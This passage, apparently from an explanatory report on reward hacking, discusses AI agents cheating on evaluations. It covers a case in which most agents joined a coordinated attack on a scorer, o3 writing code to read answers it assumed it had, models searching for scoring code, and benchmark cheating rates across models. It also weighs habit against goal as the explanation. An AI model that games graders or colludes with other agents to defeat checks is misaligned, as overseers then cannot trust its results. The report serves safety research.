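Many of the tasks were also impossible, or nearly so. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it appeared to have no solution.

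Some agents have acted in ways that maximizing their own score doesn't explain. Wijk and colleagues found agents that ran experiments to benefit the others at the risk of failing their own tasks, although some of these believed they had already spoiled their chances. Other agents recognized that the attack was wrong and refused to take part, so something their score left out evidently affected what they did. But refusal was rare. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it.

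Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary of the investigation that the most common reason agents gave for joining was to learn about the scorer. Others were looking for solutions to particular tasks or for shared resources. These reasons come from the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, which may not fully explain their behaviour. The investigators also had to rely on AI models, which they describe as often unreliable, to sort through more than a thousand very long transcripts.

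### How typical the cases are

People report cases like these because they are striking, and they rarely write about agents that had a chance to cheat and didn't. METR concentrated on o3 because it had many examples from that model, yet it found reward hacking in less than 1% of o3's runs on HCAST.

Systematic tests give a better idea of how common cheating is, but their results vary widely. On CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety, the cheating rate was 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 78% for xAI's Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The security company Gray Swan ran a different test with 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists that test's cheating rates, from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Opus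 5.5 at 4.1%. Gray Swan published these figures on 1 December 2026 and says it pays for the tests itself, according to Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*.

How often a model cheats depends on the test, so no single percentage describes its tendency to cheat. But models differ so much on the same test that a high rate of cheating can't be an unavoidable result of training with rewards.

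The software and instructions around a model also matter. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model compromised computer systems while working on ExploitGym. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT service. METR's short warnings to o3 had almost no effect, but OpenAI changed much more than one sentence and used a different model.

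### Learned habits or generalised goals

These language models don't compute a written score for each candidate action, and METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores on METR's tests. The argument about unscored differences applies more directly to the models' earlier training, where a reward for right answers strengthens copying them as much as working them out. OpenAI found that attempts to locate hidden files or scoring code became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, and that training reinforced this behaviour.

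Such rewards may have taught a network habits, such as searching for the scoring code whenever a task is difficult. In the coding contest task, o3 often assumed it had been given the answers and wrote code to read them, although there weren't any. METR thinks training may have instilled this behaviour. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a simpler habit. A reward model at OpenAI gave higher scores to texts that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models trained on it began to mention them. This is a small-scale example of over-optimising a reward model, and we can explain it without supposing the models had any goal involving goblins.

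Alternatively, training may have produced a more general goal, such as passing whatever check seems to apply. This fits the Hugging Face incident better than a collection of fixed tricks does, because the agents made long plans to get past a check they had only read about. But a habit of reasoning about graders could lead to the same plans, and a broad and flexible enough habit is hard to distinguish from a goal.

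METR's warnings to o3 don't show whether it cheats out of habit or because its goal is to score highly. Telling a model not to cheat leaves the scoring code unchanged, so both explanations predict that it will keep cheating. Changing what the model believes about the scorer is more informative. Højmark and colleagues did this and found that o3 kept or broke a promise depending on what it had read about its grader.

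Researchers could do the same with the ExploitGym agents by telling some of them, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the flag. If those agents submitted the flag and stopped, that would suggest they had been working for the score. If they continued the attack, habit or cooperation with the other agents would be a better explanation. Wijk and colleagues couldn't try this on the main model because they had no way to query it, and OpenAI told them its own researchers didn't either.
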